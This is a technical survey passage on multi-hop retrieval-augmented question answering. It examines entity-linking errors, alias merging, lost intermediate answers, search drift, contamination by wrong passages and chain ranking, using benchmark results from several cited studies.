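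Exact matching merges different entities that share a name. If both songs appear in the text as "Seek and Destroy", they become one node with two composers, Metallica and the Geto Boys. A question about the Geto Boys song could then lead to the San Francisco Symphony. Each triple along the way would be true of one of the songs, so checking the triples one at a time would not catch the error.

Exact matching also splits one entity across several nodes. If one passage has "Metallica" and another has "the band Metallica", the first triple of the chain ends at one node and the second begins at the other, so the search cannot get past the first hop even with the right seed.

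Lee and colleagues used a language model to repair split entities. They grouped similar claims and asked the model which names within a group were equivalent. When two names always meant the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States", they merged the nodes. When the names were equivalent only in context, such as "the Biden administration" and "the U.S. government", they kept both nodes and copied each node's relations to the other. They generated about 200 questions for each chain length and counted how many depended on at least one of these added links.

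The share of questions that needed at least one added link was high, especially in health news, where drugs and diseases have many names. It also rose with the number of hops. A chain of k hops has k − 1 joins, where one triple connects to the next. If each join independently needs an added link with probability s, this share is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹. The "per join" columns give s, calculated from this formula.

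| Hops | Health questions needing an added link | Per join | Sports questions needing an added link | Per join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.8% | 51% | 19.9% | 20% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 30% | 19.7% | 10% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 27% | 34.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 29% | 37.4% | 11% |

In questions with three or more hops, the share of joins that need an alias link is roughly constant, at just under 30% for health and just over 10% for sports. The share is higher in two-hop questions. Beyond two hops, longer chains seem to need alias links more often because they have more joins, not harder ones.

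These percentages describe generated questions, not the failures of a retrieval system. A system that searches text might find the same evidence without any alias link. The language model also judges equivalence imperfectly. For example, Lee and colleagues class "bird flu (H5N1)" and "H5N1 virus" as exactly equivalent, although the first is a disease and the second is the virus that causes it.

Syahfaril and colleagues tested a search that treats aliases as one entity. They linked two names if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.88, and linked long extracted phrases to the entity names inside them. With "alias merging" on, the search expanded from an entity and all its linked names at once. They used 500 validation questions from each of three datasets.

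| F1 | PopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on | 0.767 | 0.483 | 0.736 |
| Merging off | 0.771 | 0.520 | 0.755 |

Merging made the results worse on all three, and on MuSiQue it was worse than using the plain graph with no added links (0.507). Syahfaril and colleagues suggest that it fills the candidate pool with passages on related topics, which push the right ones out of the top five. But on MuSiQue and HotpotQA they found no significant difference in Recall@10 between merging off and merging at similarity thresholds from 0.84 to 0.92. F1 can still fall because the reader sees only five passages, so a gold passage that drops from fourth place to seventh can make the reader miss an answer without changing Recall@10. Syahfaril and colleagues report no significance test for the F1 differences.

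The links were also poor. Embedding similarity joined "25 august" to "august 20" and "525" to "572". Syahfaril and colleagues propose a filter to stop two numbers from being joined, but have not built it.

A narrower fix may have worked better. When the extractor writes a long phrase where a name should be, Syahfaril and colleagues add an edge from the other entity in the triple directly to the name inside the phrase. The search follows these edges even with merging off. The graph with all the added edges scored 0.520 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.507 for the plain graph, and they think these direct edges probably explain the gain.

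The two groups' findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues found that many chains cannot be built without alias links, and Syahfaril and colleagues found that following every likely alias at every step adds too much noise. A sensible compromise would be to check each alias link before adding it and follow one only when a chain would otherwise break, but neither group tested this.

### Losses before ranking begins

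Syahfaril and colleagues also measured how often their system lost evidence at each stage on their 500 MuSiQue validation questions. For 25% of the questions, the correct named entity was not among the seeds, even though the system keeps up to ten. It extracted only 1.75 names per question on average.

For 31.6% of the questions, the first expansion from the seeds missed at least one gold passage. This was the largest loss they measured over the full set, and it came before the system had ranked anything. They list three possible causes, which their data cannot separate:

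- The search started from the wrong seeds.
- The entities in the gold passage were missing from the graph.
- The extractor never wrote down a triple that the chain needed.

The search procedure could be a fourth cause. The expansion stops once it finds five passages above a fairly low similarity threshold, which may be before it reaches the later hops.

A quarter of the 500 questions (125) lacked the right seed, and 31.6% (158) lost a gold passage. Missing seeds can therefore explain at most about 79% of the 158 cases. The true figure is probably lower, because a question can name two entities and the search may still reach the evidence from the one matched correctly. The researchers could check this by supplying the correct seeds and counting how many of the 158 questions still lost a passage.

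### Tests with wrong seeds

Fu and colleagues tested their system, S-Path-RAG, by corrupting its seeds. In one test, they replaced between 20% and 80% of the gold entities with distractors chosen from the three most likely wrong candidates. S-Path-RAG kept 92.1% of the F1 it had with clean seeds, compared with 80.5% for RoG, an earlier system that combines a language model with a knowledge graph. In another test, they removed the correct seed entirely and let S-Path-RAG add entities with similar embeddings. They report 78.3% F1 for S-Path-RAG and 65.2% for GNN-RAG, which searches the graph with a neural network. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,000 questions.

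The differences are large and statistically significant, but Fu and colleagues give only one figure for the whole range from 20% to 80% noise, so readers can't see how quickly performance falls as noise increases. They also compare S-Path-RAG with a different system in each test and do not name the dataset.

The 78.3% is ambiguous too. It makes more sense as a share of the clean score than as an ordinary F1 score, which would be no worse than the 78.2 that S-Path-RAG scored on WebQSP with its seeds intact. What the test shows then depends on which dataset it used. On WebQSP, S-Path-RAG without its seed would score about 61 (78.3% of 78.2). That is barely better than the 59.2 that LLaMA2-Chat-7B, a language model of the type and size used in S-Path-RAG, scores in the same paper without any search. On CWQ, S-Path-RAG would score about 59 (78.3% of 75.2), compared with 31.1 for the model alone,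 which would be strong evidence that the system can recover.

### Link confidence and chain length

S-Path-RAG also lowers the weight of chains that pass through doubtful entities. If a chain has weight α and its entities have link confidences c₁, c₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1, the adjusted weight is

α × c₁^ρ × c₂^ρ × … (one factor for each entity on the chain)

The exponent ρ controls how strongly confidence matters, and at ρ = 0 confidence has no effect. Fu and colleagues do not give the value they used.

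A product like this can penalize long chains, just as the chance of completing every hop falls as a chain gets longer. A chain of k hops contains k + 1 entities, so if each has confidence c and ρ is 1, the weight is multiplied by cᵏ⁺¹. At c = 0.9, a one-hop chain keeps 81% of its weight and a four-hop chain keeps 59%.

Suppose the right chain has four hops and a weight of 0.5, and a wrong one-hop chain has a weight of 0.4. Multiplying each weight by a confidence of 0.9 for every entity in the chain lowers the right chain to 0.295 and the wrong one to 0.324. The wrong chain now ranks higher only because the right chain is longer.

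The effect depends on which entities have a confidence below 1. Only seeds come from the linker. The system reaches the other entities by following triples, so there is no name to match and no obvious reason to doubt them. If those entities have a confidence of 1, the score of a chain with one seed shrinks by the same factor at any length. Fu and colleagues describe the adjustment as a bias toward confident seeds, which suggests that the other entities have a confidence of 1, but their formula multiplies over every entity on the chain and they do not give a value for the others. An implementation should either set those values to 1 or use the geometric mean of the confidences, which does not shrink as a chain gets longer.

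### When the benchmark supplies the seed

Many published results on knowledge graphs do not test entity linking. Feng and colleagues note that recent work, including RoG and UniKGQA, commonly assumes that the correct entity identifiers are already available. The datasets make this easy because WebQSP records the Freebase identifier of each question's main entity, and MetaQA puts square brackets around the entity's name in the question.

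In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) use a dataset's annotated question entities where they exist. Otherwise, a language model extracts the names from the question, and the system takes only the first Wikidata search result for each one. If a more famous entity shares the name, the system could easily choose it over the right one.

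In Think-on-Graph, Sun and colleagues describe a language model that extracts the main entities from the question. They do not explain in their method section how the system matches an extracted name to a Freebase entry, and their account of the main experiments does not specify whether the system used its own matches or the annotated ones.

Fu and colleagues' noise test replaced "gold entities", which implies that the clean runs started from the correct entities. The 92.1% would then be measured against perfect linking rather than a linker's ordinary performance.

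Supplying the seed is reasonable for comparing ways of searching a graph, but it can mislead readers who take the score as an estimate of how a system would do on real users' questions. A system that answers 80% of questions correctly from the right seed could fall to 60% if its linker misses the seed as often as Syahfaril and colleagues' does and it gets all of those questions wrong. Comparisons can also be unfair if one system has to find its own entities while another is given them.

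A paper should therefore report two scores, one with the supplied entities and one with the system's own linking. The difference is how much linking errors lower the score.

### Repairs

The most common fix is to keep several candidate entities, as both S-Path-RAG and Syahfaril and colleagues' system do. This helps when the right entity is on the list but not ranked first, but not when the system has missed the name or left the right entity off the list. A quarter of the MuSiQue questions still lacked the right seed entity with up to ten seeds allowed. Neither group compares results from one seed with results from several, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

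Neighbor expansion adds entities whose embeddings are close to those of the seeds, so it could recover an entity whose alias is missing from the graph. The best evidence for this is Fu and colleagues' test with the seed removed, but they did not run S-Path-RAG without the expansion, so the result may be due more to other parts of the system or to the language model's memory. The main risk is that similar names often belong to different things, as in the false date and number matches that Syahfaril and colleagues found.

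A system can also ask for clarification. In S-Path-RAG, the language model can report that an entity is ambiguous, and a component called the mapper then changes the graph search without asking the user. When Fu and colleagues removed the mapper, F1 fell by 4.5 points on WebQSP and 4.9 on CWQ. But the mapper also handles all the model's other requests, such as checking whether a triple exists, so only part of that loss can be due to linking names to entities. Asking the user which "Seek and Destroy" they mean would be more reliable when the question is ambiguous, but it would not help when the graph uses a different name for the entity.

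When linking fails, a system can fall back on dense retrieval, which ignores the graph and searches for passages whose embeddings are similar to the question's. HippoRAG 2 does this, so it always returns five passages. Syahfaril and colleagues left the fallback out to measure what the graph could do alone. They call adding it an obvious improvement but have not tested it.

Their system returned nothing for 53 of 293 test questions (18%) from NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, but for only 22 of 1,000 from Natural Questions and 13 of 1,000 from MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, a fallback that starts only when the search returns nothing could therefore correct at most 1.3% of answers. In most cases where the right seed was missing, the system searched from the wrong seeds and still returned passages. To catch those cases, it would need to run the dense search alongside the graph search,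 or detect that the passages it found do not answer the question.

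## Carrying each intermediate answer into the next search

A system can start from the right seed entity, make the first hop correctly and still fail if its second search leaves out the name that the first one found. Suppose it has learned that Metallica composed *Seek and Destroy*. If it then searches for "With what symphony did that band collaborate?", the query doesn't name the band, so passages about any orchestra that has played with a band will match about equally well.

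*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) traces this kind of break on a three-hop question from MuSiQue, which asks what station Greyhound buses use in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed a band. The chain runs from the album to Kevin Drew, then to Toronto, then to Toronto's coach terminal. HippoRAG 2, which searches its graph once, finds Drew but nothing about the band or Toronto, and answers from a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia. IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching and keeps everything in one long prompt, retrieves all three gold passages and writes that the band is from Toronto, but still answers with the Philadelphia terminal.

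On MuSiQue's three-hop questions, a single search with the original question retrieved the full chain 7% of the time, and most graph-based systems reached 6–10%. Systems that search repeatedly, using each answer in the next query, reached 19–41%. Kang and Li sort the remaining errors of these repeated searches into four types.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The system writes its sub-questions in advance and guesses or skips a bridge entity | It looks up the record label of the *Top Gun* theme's composer instead of its guitarist |
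| Dependency | The system searches for a later hop before it has the earlier answer | It searches for the city where "the performer" formed a band before finding the performer |
| Rewriting | The next sub-question keeps a placeholder or gets the wrong name | It searches for "that band" instead of "Metallica" |
| Tracking | The model overlooks a fact it has already found | It notes Toronto, then answers with Philadelphia |

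### Sub-questions without a name

The rewriting error is the best measured. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, call its effect "lost-in-retrieval". In one example, the system must find the hometown of the author of a novel about a male roe deer. It correctly identifies Felix Salten, but then searches with the sub-question "What was the home city of this author?", retrieves a passage about J.K. Rowling, and answers Yate instead of Vienna.

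They measured Recall@2 for the first two sub-questions of 300 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. On average, it was 18.29% lower for the second sub-question. That drop alone does not prove that the missing name caused it, because second-hop passages could be harder to find anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which they put the name back and searched again.

| Recall@2 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
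|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.5% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Second sub-question, original wording | 40.9% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| Second sub-question, with the name restored | 58.8% | 54.3% | 61.8% |

Only the wording changed between the last two rows. After that change, the second sub-question did better than the first on two of the three datasets.

In ChainRAG, a language model splits the question into sub-questions, and the system retrieves sentences for the first one and answers it. Before the next search, the system checks the next sub-question for words such as "this", "it" or "they". If it finds one, the model rewrites the sub-question using the earlier answers, so that "this author" becomes "Felix Salten".

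Without the rewriting step, ChainRAG's F1 on MuSiQue fell from 50.5 to 38.2. Removing its graph of linked sentences, a much more elaborate component, lowered F1 by only 2.6 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, removing the rewriting step lowered F1 only from 62.6 to 59.7, because many of those questions split into two sub-questions that do not depend on each other.

The repair often fails, though. Zhu and colleagues checked 600 questions by hand and found that the model had restored names correctly in 79.3% of cases on average. On MuSiQue, questions with a wrongly restored name had an F1 of 39.8, against 54.3 for questions with no error in the splitting or the names. Some of that gap may exist because hard questions make both wrong names and wrong answers more likely. A check for pronouns could also miss a phrase like "the performer".

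ChainRAG also has nothing to insert into the next sub-question if the first goes unanswered. One question asks for the record label of the performer who released *All Your Faded Things*. The system retrieved a passage that credits Anna Oxygen, but the model replied that it could not answer. The second sub-question therefore still said "this performer", and the search found a pianist on Blue Note. The correct label is Kill Rock Stars.

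### Writing each sub-question after the previous answer

A system can avoid the rewriting step by waiting for the first answer before it writes the second sub-question. DER-RAG, the system in Lee and Lim's *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026), does this. Its model receives the original question, the sub-questions and answers so far, and a prompt that forbids pronouns and requires the actual name.

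They compared three ways of splitting the question, all using the same basic retrieval system. The figures are F1 scores on 200 questions from each dataset.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all sub-questions in advance | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Write them in advance, then restore names (ChainRAG's method) | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| Write each one after the previous answer | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

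Writing the sub-questions in sequence was 4.4 points better than restoring names afterward on the first two datasets, but slightly worse on HotpotQA. When Lee and Lim replaced ChainRAG's rewriting step with this method, F1 rose on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 6.9 points.

Comparison questions are an exception because they already name everything the system has to look up. DER-RAG asks a model whether a question is a comparison and, if it is, writes both sub-questions at once. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) supports treating comparisons separately. It took 2WikiMultihopQA questions where the first hop had succeeded and ranked candidates for the second hop either by the original question or by the bridge information. It scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a needed passage ranks above an unneeded one. Ranking by the original question scored 0.65 higher on comparisons, while ranking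 by the bridge information scored 0.11 and 0.12 higher on the two question types where the bridge names the next entity. The candidates came from a search with the original question, so the test may understate how much a bridge entity helps when a system searches the whole collection.

DER-RAG has not been shown to handle long chains. It predicts the number of sub-questions at the start, and it never predicted more than two in the tests, even on MuSiQue. Lee and Lim take this as a sign that two-hop questions dominate the benchmarks. But 482 of the 1,000 MuSiQue questions that Wei and colleagues used have three or four hops, so DER-RAG has probably combined two hops in one search on some questions.

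Kang and Li's system, DeFT-RAG, also writes one complete sub-question at a time but does not fix the number in advance. Ordinary code, not a model, stores each sub-question and its answer in a table. The model reads this table instead of a growing prompt of passages, which should prevent tracking errors like the one over Toronto. DeFT-RAG retrieved the full chain for more questions of three or more hops than any other system Kang and Li tested.

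It can also reuse answers across questions. With a shared store of answers for 1,000 MuSiQue questions, 23.1% of sub-questions needed no new search, and accuracy did not fall. But a wrong answer in the store could spread to other questions, so a working system would need a way to remove wrong answers.

### Sentences without a subject

The retrieved text can also lack the name. Many systems split passages into sentences because short units are easier to match, but a sentence that begins with "He" or "It" may be useless on its own. Lee and Lim call this problem "lost-in-generation".

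The best example is a question that asks for the number, in the Roud Folk Song Index (a catalog of folk songs), of the nursery rhyme that inspired *What Are Little Girls Made Of?* ChainRAG found the rhyme, "What Are Little Boys Made Of?", and put its name into the second sub-question. The search returned four sentences that each contained the words "It has a Roud Folk Song Index number of" followed by a different number. The right sentence was among them, but the model could not tell which one it was and chose the wrong one.

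DER-RAG puts the main subject of the source passage in front of each sentence before passing it to the reader model. When the sentence with 821 began with the name of the right rhyme, the model answered correctly. A language model identifies the subject of each passage once, in advance, which cost $1.15 for the 5,927 passages in the three test collections. The search still uses the original sentences, so adding the subject changes only the reader model's input.

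To test the effect without any search errors, Lee and Lim gave the reader the gold passages and some distractors in three forms.

| F1 with the gold passages always present | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 49.2 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Separate sentences | 46.2 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Separate sentences with the subject added | 47.9 | 64.6 | 65.2 |

Splitting lowered scores by 2 to 3 points, and adding the subject recovered most or all of the loss. These differences are small for 200 questions, but they are in the same direction on every dataset. With ordinary retrieval, adding the subject raised F1 by 3.0 points on MuSiQue, 9.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.0 on HotpotQA. Exact match on MuSiQue fell by half a point in both tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.2-point gain reported in the paper's introduction.

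The figures below compare the full system, using GPT-4o-mini as the language model, with ChainRAG. Each figure is for the better of that system's two ways of writing the final answer, averaged over three runs.

| F1 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainRAG | 51.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| DER-RAG | 57.1 | 71.4 | 63.4 |

LongRAG, which retrieves much longer units of text, scored 66.6 on HotpotQA, higher than both. DER-RAG gives each passage only one subject, so it can mislabel a sentence about someone else.

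### Search drift

An agent that writes its own searches can lose an intermediate answer even when no sub-question contains an unresolved pronoun. Wei and colleagues' agent did this on the *North Star* question when it mistook William Cooper Nell for the publisher. Wei and colleagues call it "search drift" when a search stops pursuing an unanswered sub-question although the evidence is within reach.

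*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of drift, using a question whose answer depends on identifying Einstein. In wrong-anchor drift, the agent switches to a related entity from the retrieved text, in this case the physicist Philipp Lenard. In constraint drift, it drops a condition, such as the year of the award. In local-topic drift, it reads about the history of the photoelectric effect instead of finding out where Einstein studied. Each search looks reasonable given the one before, so the drift is hard to notice during the search.

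In a log, drift looks the same as a bad search engine, because the needed passage is missing either way. Wei and colleagues argue that the two can be separated by changing only how the agent chooses its queries, while keeping the search tool and the collection fixed. Suppose an agent never retrieves the passage about Metallica and the orchestra. Either no query would have returned it (the passage was unreachable), or some query would have, but the agent never tried that query (the passage was unasked). If the passage turns up after the change, it was reachable all along. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because another query might still have worked and nobody can try them all.

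The argument holds for individual passages, but a fall in the total number of missing passages is not a count of drifted searches, because two agents can fail on different questions, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They report only totals, but they could get a minimum for drift by matching the runs question by question and counting the passages that the baseline missed and the other agent found.

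### A list of open sub-questions

The change they made was to give the agent a checklist. Their system, ExecutionRAG, works as follows:

1. It searches once with the original question.
2. A language model reads the question and the passages found, and writes a list of sub-questions. It marks one as active and the others as pending.
3. The agent picks an open sub-question and builds a query from the original question, that sub-question, and a note on what is still missing.
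4. The model updates the sub-questions that the new passages bear on. It marks one as resolved when the evidence is sufficient, or as retired when the evidence contradicts it.
5. The agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until no sub-question is open, then answers. After 15 rounds, or 128,000 tokens of text, it has to answer with what it has.

Ordinary code ensures that a sub-question leaves the list only if the model explicitly retires it, and that the model cannot delete the record of supporting passages. The code does not check whether the model was right to mark a sub-question as resolved.

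Retiring a sub-question lets the agent undo a wrong assumption. One four-hop question asks when the birthplace of the performer of *Ah Via Musicom* became the capital of the state that Knowles is from. An item in the first list of sub-questions gave the birthplace as Houston. After reading that Austin is the capital of Texas, the model retired that item. The agent then searched for the performer, Eric Johnson, confirmed that he was born in Austin, and correctly answered 1839. The agent without a list read some of the same passages but answered 1836.

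The list does not always work as described. On a question about a feast day in the city where a music company has its headquarters, the model initially marked the feast as active, although the agent could not look it up without knowing the city. The agent still searched for the company first. In the printed log for the *North Star* question, the agent answered while one item was still active.

### Fewer missing passages, almost as many wrong answers

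Wei and colleagues compared results with and without the list on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using two embedding models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM below) and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (Qwen3).

| Wrong answers | MiniLM, no list | MiniLM, list | Qwen3, no list | Qwen3, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
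| Judge error | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Wrong answers that lacked a required passage fell by 148 with one embedding model and 109 with the other, but total wrong answers fell by only 18 and 5. This was because the agent more often had the evidence but answered wrongly, marked a sub-question as resolved too early, or gave up.

Some of this shift comes from the labeling, because only the agent with the list leaves a record of its premature answers. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the shift that the list makes the model reason worse. With Qwen3, cases of missing evidence would have fallen by 33 instead of 109 if the reasoning errors with complete evidence had stayed at 45.

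The totals for MiniLM also do not match the paper's accuracy table. ExecutionRAG's accuracy there is 50.2%, which implies 498 wrong answers, but the total in the failure analysis is 533. Wei and colleagues note that this total is larger but do not explain why. According to the accuracy table, the list raised accuracy by 5.3 points with MiniLM and only 0.5 with Qwen3.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping track of sub-questions. With MiniLM, the agent with the list read 43% more retrieved text per MuSiQue question and cost nearly twice as much, so it may have found some passages by reading more. This does not affect the argument that those passages were reachable. The evidence for the list itself is better on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the two agents read about the same amount and accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with the list. On MuSiQue, an agent that wrote the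 list once and never updated it scored 48.3%, so most of the 5.3-point gain may come from writing the sub-questions down rather than updating them.

Long chains remained the hardest. With MiniLM and the list, missing evidence caused 37% of wrong answers on two-hop questions, 44% on three-hop and 55% on four-hop questions.

Another way to recover a missed page is to follow links from pages the agent has already found. *DetouR* (2026) found that the missing page was among the top five link targets in only 39% of cases on 2WikiMultihopQA and 22% on HotpotQA. Choosing perfectly among those links would raise exact match by at most 3.1 and 2.8 points, respectively.

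### Wrong passages in later searches

When a system uses each intermediate answer in its next search, an early mistake can misdirect the later searches. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a four-hop question whose correct chain is California, Samuel Brannan, Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system got California right, then accepted Francis J. Banfield as the person without supporting evidence. Its next two searches led to New York City and then New Jersey. Both answers fitted Banfield, so nothing in the passages signaled an error. The paper suggests holding back uncertain answers, rejecting unsupported ones, or keeping several alternatives, but tests none of these. In an example from *PRO-Step* (2026), a system that had wrongly taken a television network as its intermediate target repeated the same futile search four times.

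Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, measured how common such contamination is. Their retriever uses no language model. At each step, it embeds the question and all the passages found so far together, then fetches the most similar new passage, so a wrong passage stays in every later query. They ran it for four steps on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and counted how often the passages found so far included a wrong one. The last row of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that the previous search found a gold passage when every search before it had.

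| Four-hop questions | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong passage is already present | 19% | 70% | 89% |
| All passages so far are gold | 81% | 30% | 11% |
| Success of the previous search after a clean start | 81% | 37% | 37% |

The first search, which uses only the question, succeeds 81% of the time. The second succeeds only 37% of the time, even though it starts from a correct passage. Most chains on these questions therefore fail right after a correct first hop, before contamination can have any effect.

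Contamination then makes recovery less likely. Across questions of all lengths, the retriever found a missing gold passage in 67% of clean states and 28% of contaminated ones, where a state is the question plus the passages found so far. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce both more wrong passages and more failures.

To isolate the effect of the wrong passages, Qiu and colleagues deleted them from 1,358 contaminated states and let the retriever choose again. Its success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the wrong passages had prevented about a third of the successes it would otherwise have had. The new rate was still far below the 67% for states that were clean from the start, so most of the difference was due to harder questions. These percentages may not apply to an agent that writes a fresh query each time, because it could ignore a wrong passage.

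### Training on the system's own mistakes

Developers usually train such a retriever only on histories of gold passages, so it never learns what to do after a mistake. Qiu and colleagues changed the training histories and kept the model, the loss function and the amount of training data the same. At the start of each pass through the data, they ran the current retriever on the training questions. Half of the training examples used the histories from these runs, including the mistakes, and the correct output for each was the earliest gold passage still missing.

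| Success in finding a missing gold passage | Usual training | Training on own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong passage so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One wrong passage | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more wrong passages | 14.5% | 29.2% |

The retriever improved a lot on contaminated histories but barely on clean ones. Deleting the wrong passages now added 2.2 points, down from 11.3. The share of MuSiQue questions with every gold passage in the top five rose from 44.6% to 50.5%, and a reader model's exact match rose from 38.6 to 44.1. Randomly inserting wrong passages into gold histories produced about half of the gain in complete chains, and the rest came from collecting new mistakes as the retriever changed. These comparisons use one training run per method, although five runs of the new method differed little on MuSiQue.

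The method needs training questions whose gold passages are listed in order, which many organizations will not have for their own documents. It also did not solve long chains. The retriever still found every gold passage in its top five for fewer than 10% of four-hop questions.

Niu and colleagues apply a similar idea to a small language model that acts as a search agent. At each point in the agent's own searches, a teacher model writes a brief with the original target, the key constraints, the confirmed evidence, what is missing, and whether the search has drifted. If the agent's next step is wrong, the teacher writes a better one, and training teaches the agent to prefer it. The agent does not need the brief after training. Compared with the same model trained on complete search records, the agent scored 5.6 points higher in exact match on Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, and 4.8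 points higher in accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of longer searches.

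## Ranking chains so that a plausible wrong one does not win

A system that starts from the right song and includes "Metallica" in its second search still collects many passages and paths that don't lead to the answer. It has to rank them because the reader model usually receives only the top few. Fu and colleagues attributed 28% of their sampled failures to ranking.

### Similarity, cross-encoders and language models

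The scorer that needs the least computation is a bi-encoder, a model that converts the question and each passage into embeddings separately. The system then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because the system can compute the passage embeddings in advance, it can score a large collection quickly.

A cross-encoder takes the question and a passage as a single input and returns a relevance score. It can match a description in the question, such as "the band that composed Seek and Destroy", with a name in the passage. Embedding the question and passage separately captures such matches poorly. But a cross-encoder has to run once for every candidate passage, so systems usually apply it only to a shortlist.

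Syahfaril and colleagues use both scorers in their system, SHREK, and let the cross-encoder score several passages joined together:

1. The system collects passages around the seed entities and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.
2. The cross-encoder scores each of the 30 alone, and the system keeps the best ten as starting points.
3. From each starting point, the system follows triples to a second passage, joins the two texts and scores the pair against the question. It keeps the best five pairs.
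4. It extends the best three pairs with a third passage and scores the result in the same way.
5. It gives the reader five passages: the best starting point, then second passages alternating with other starting points. Third passages fill any places left over.

The last step protects against bad rankings. When the researchers instead filled the five places from the top-ranked chains first, F1 was lower on all three validation sets, falling from 0.483 to 0.454 on MuSiQue.

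Replacing the cross-encoder with embedding similarity reduced F1 from 0.520 to 0.159 on MuSiQue and from 0.771 to 0.030 on PopQA, a set of single-passage questions. The near-zero PopQA score suggests that something other than similarity scoring went wrong in that run, because a plain search with the same embeddings scored 61.8 out of 100 on the PopQA test set. The cross-encoder probably helps, but this comparison can't show by how much.

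A language model can also rank chains. Think-on-Graph prompts a language model to choose relations one hop at a time. PromptRank, an earlier method that Syahfaril and colleagues describe, gives a language model an entire path and scores the path by the probability the model then assigns to the question. This takes one pass of the language model per path, whereas SHREK takes one pass of a smaller cross-encoder.

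### Path cost plus meaning

In a knowledge graph, a scorer can also use the structure of the graph. Fu and colleagues give every triple a cost. For a triple e that leads from entity u through relation r to entity v, the cost is

w(e) = α × c(e) + β × (1 − sim(u, v)) + γ × π(r)

- c(e) is a structural cost of zero or more, such as a penalty for length.
- sim(u, v) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two entities.
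- π(r) is a value for the relation, which the developers estimate from data or let the system learn.
- α, β and γ are weights of zero or more that set how much each term counts.

The score of a path p with triples e₁ to eₖ, for a question q, is

score(p; q) = −(w(e₁) + … + w(eₖ)) + λ × sem(p, q)

Here sem(p, q) is a learned measure of how well the whole path matches the question, and λ sets its weight. The path with the highest score ranks first. The researchers got their best results with α and β at 0.4, γ at 0.2 and λ at 0.7.

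Only sem(p, q) depends on the question. A triple's contribution to the ranking is the same for every question, so a path through closely related entities always has an advantage.

The costs also add up as a path gets longer. Suppose that each triple has a structural cost of 1, an entity similarity of 0.5 and a relation value of 0.5 (invented numbers). Each triple then lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If sem(p, q) is a cosine, it cannot exceed 1, so the meaning term can add at most 0.7, which one extra triple cancels. A right three-hop path with a sem(p, q) of 0.9 would score −1.47 and lose to a wrong two-hop path with a sem(p, q) of only 0.2, which would score −1.26.

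Fu and colleagues call π(r) a prior, which would normally be higher for likelier relations. But the formula adds π(r) to the cost, so a likely relation would make a path rank lower. An implementation of the formula therefore needs a π(r) that is low for useful relations.

The benefit of combining structural cost with entity similarity is uncertain. On CWQ, F1 was 73.1 with structural cost alone, 74.8 with entity similarity alone and 78.2 with both. But the same paper reports 75.2 for the full system on CWQ, so the gain over similarity alone is either 3.4 points or 0.4.

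### Why a wrong chain can score higher

The running question is which symphony collaborated with the band that composed *Seek and Destroy*. Suppose a similarity scorer gives three passages these invented scores.

| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| A: the song "Seek & Destroy", by Metallica | 0.80 |
| B: Metallica's career, with one sentence on the San Francisco Symphony | 0.35 |
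| C: Kiss's live album with the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra | 0.60 |

Passage C is about the question's topic, a band that collaborated with a symphony orchestra, while most of passage B is about other things. A reader with room for two passages would therefore get A and C, and might answer "Melbourne Symphony Orchestra". Averaging the passage scores over each chain doesn't help, because the right chain (A and B) gets 0.575 and the wrong one (A and C) gets 0.70.

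Reading A and C together reveals the mistake, since A names Metallica and C names Kiss. A cross-encoder might therefore score the right pair at 0.90 and the wrong pair at 0.65 (also invented). It could still rank the wrong pair first, because that pair contains everything the question mentions: the song, a band and a symphony.

When a chain's score is the average of its passage scores, one wrong hop lowers the score less in a longer chain. Suppose each right passage scores 0.70 and a wrong one scores 0.50. One wrong passage lowers a two-hop chain from 0.70 to 0.60, but a four-hop chain only from 0.70 to 0.65. If random errors in the difference between two chains' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the wrong chain would outscore the right one in about 2% of two-hop comparisons and 16% of four-hop comparisons. A four-hop chain also has more places where a distractor can enter.

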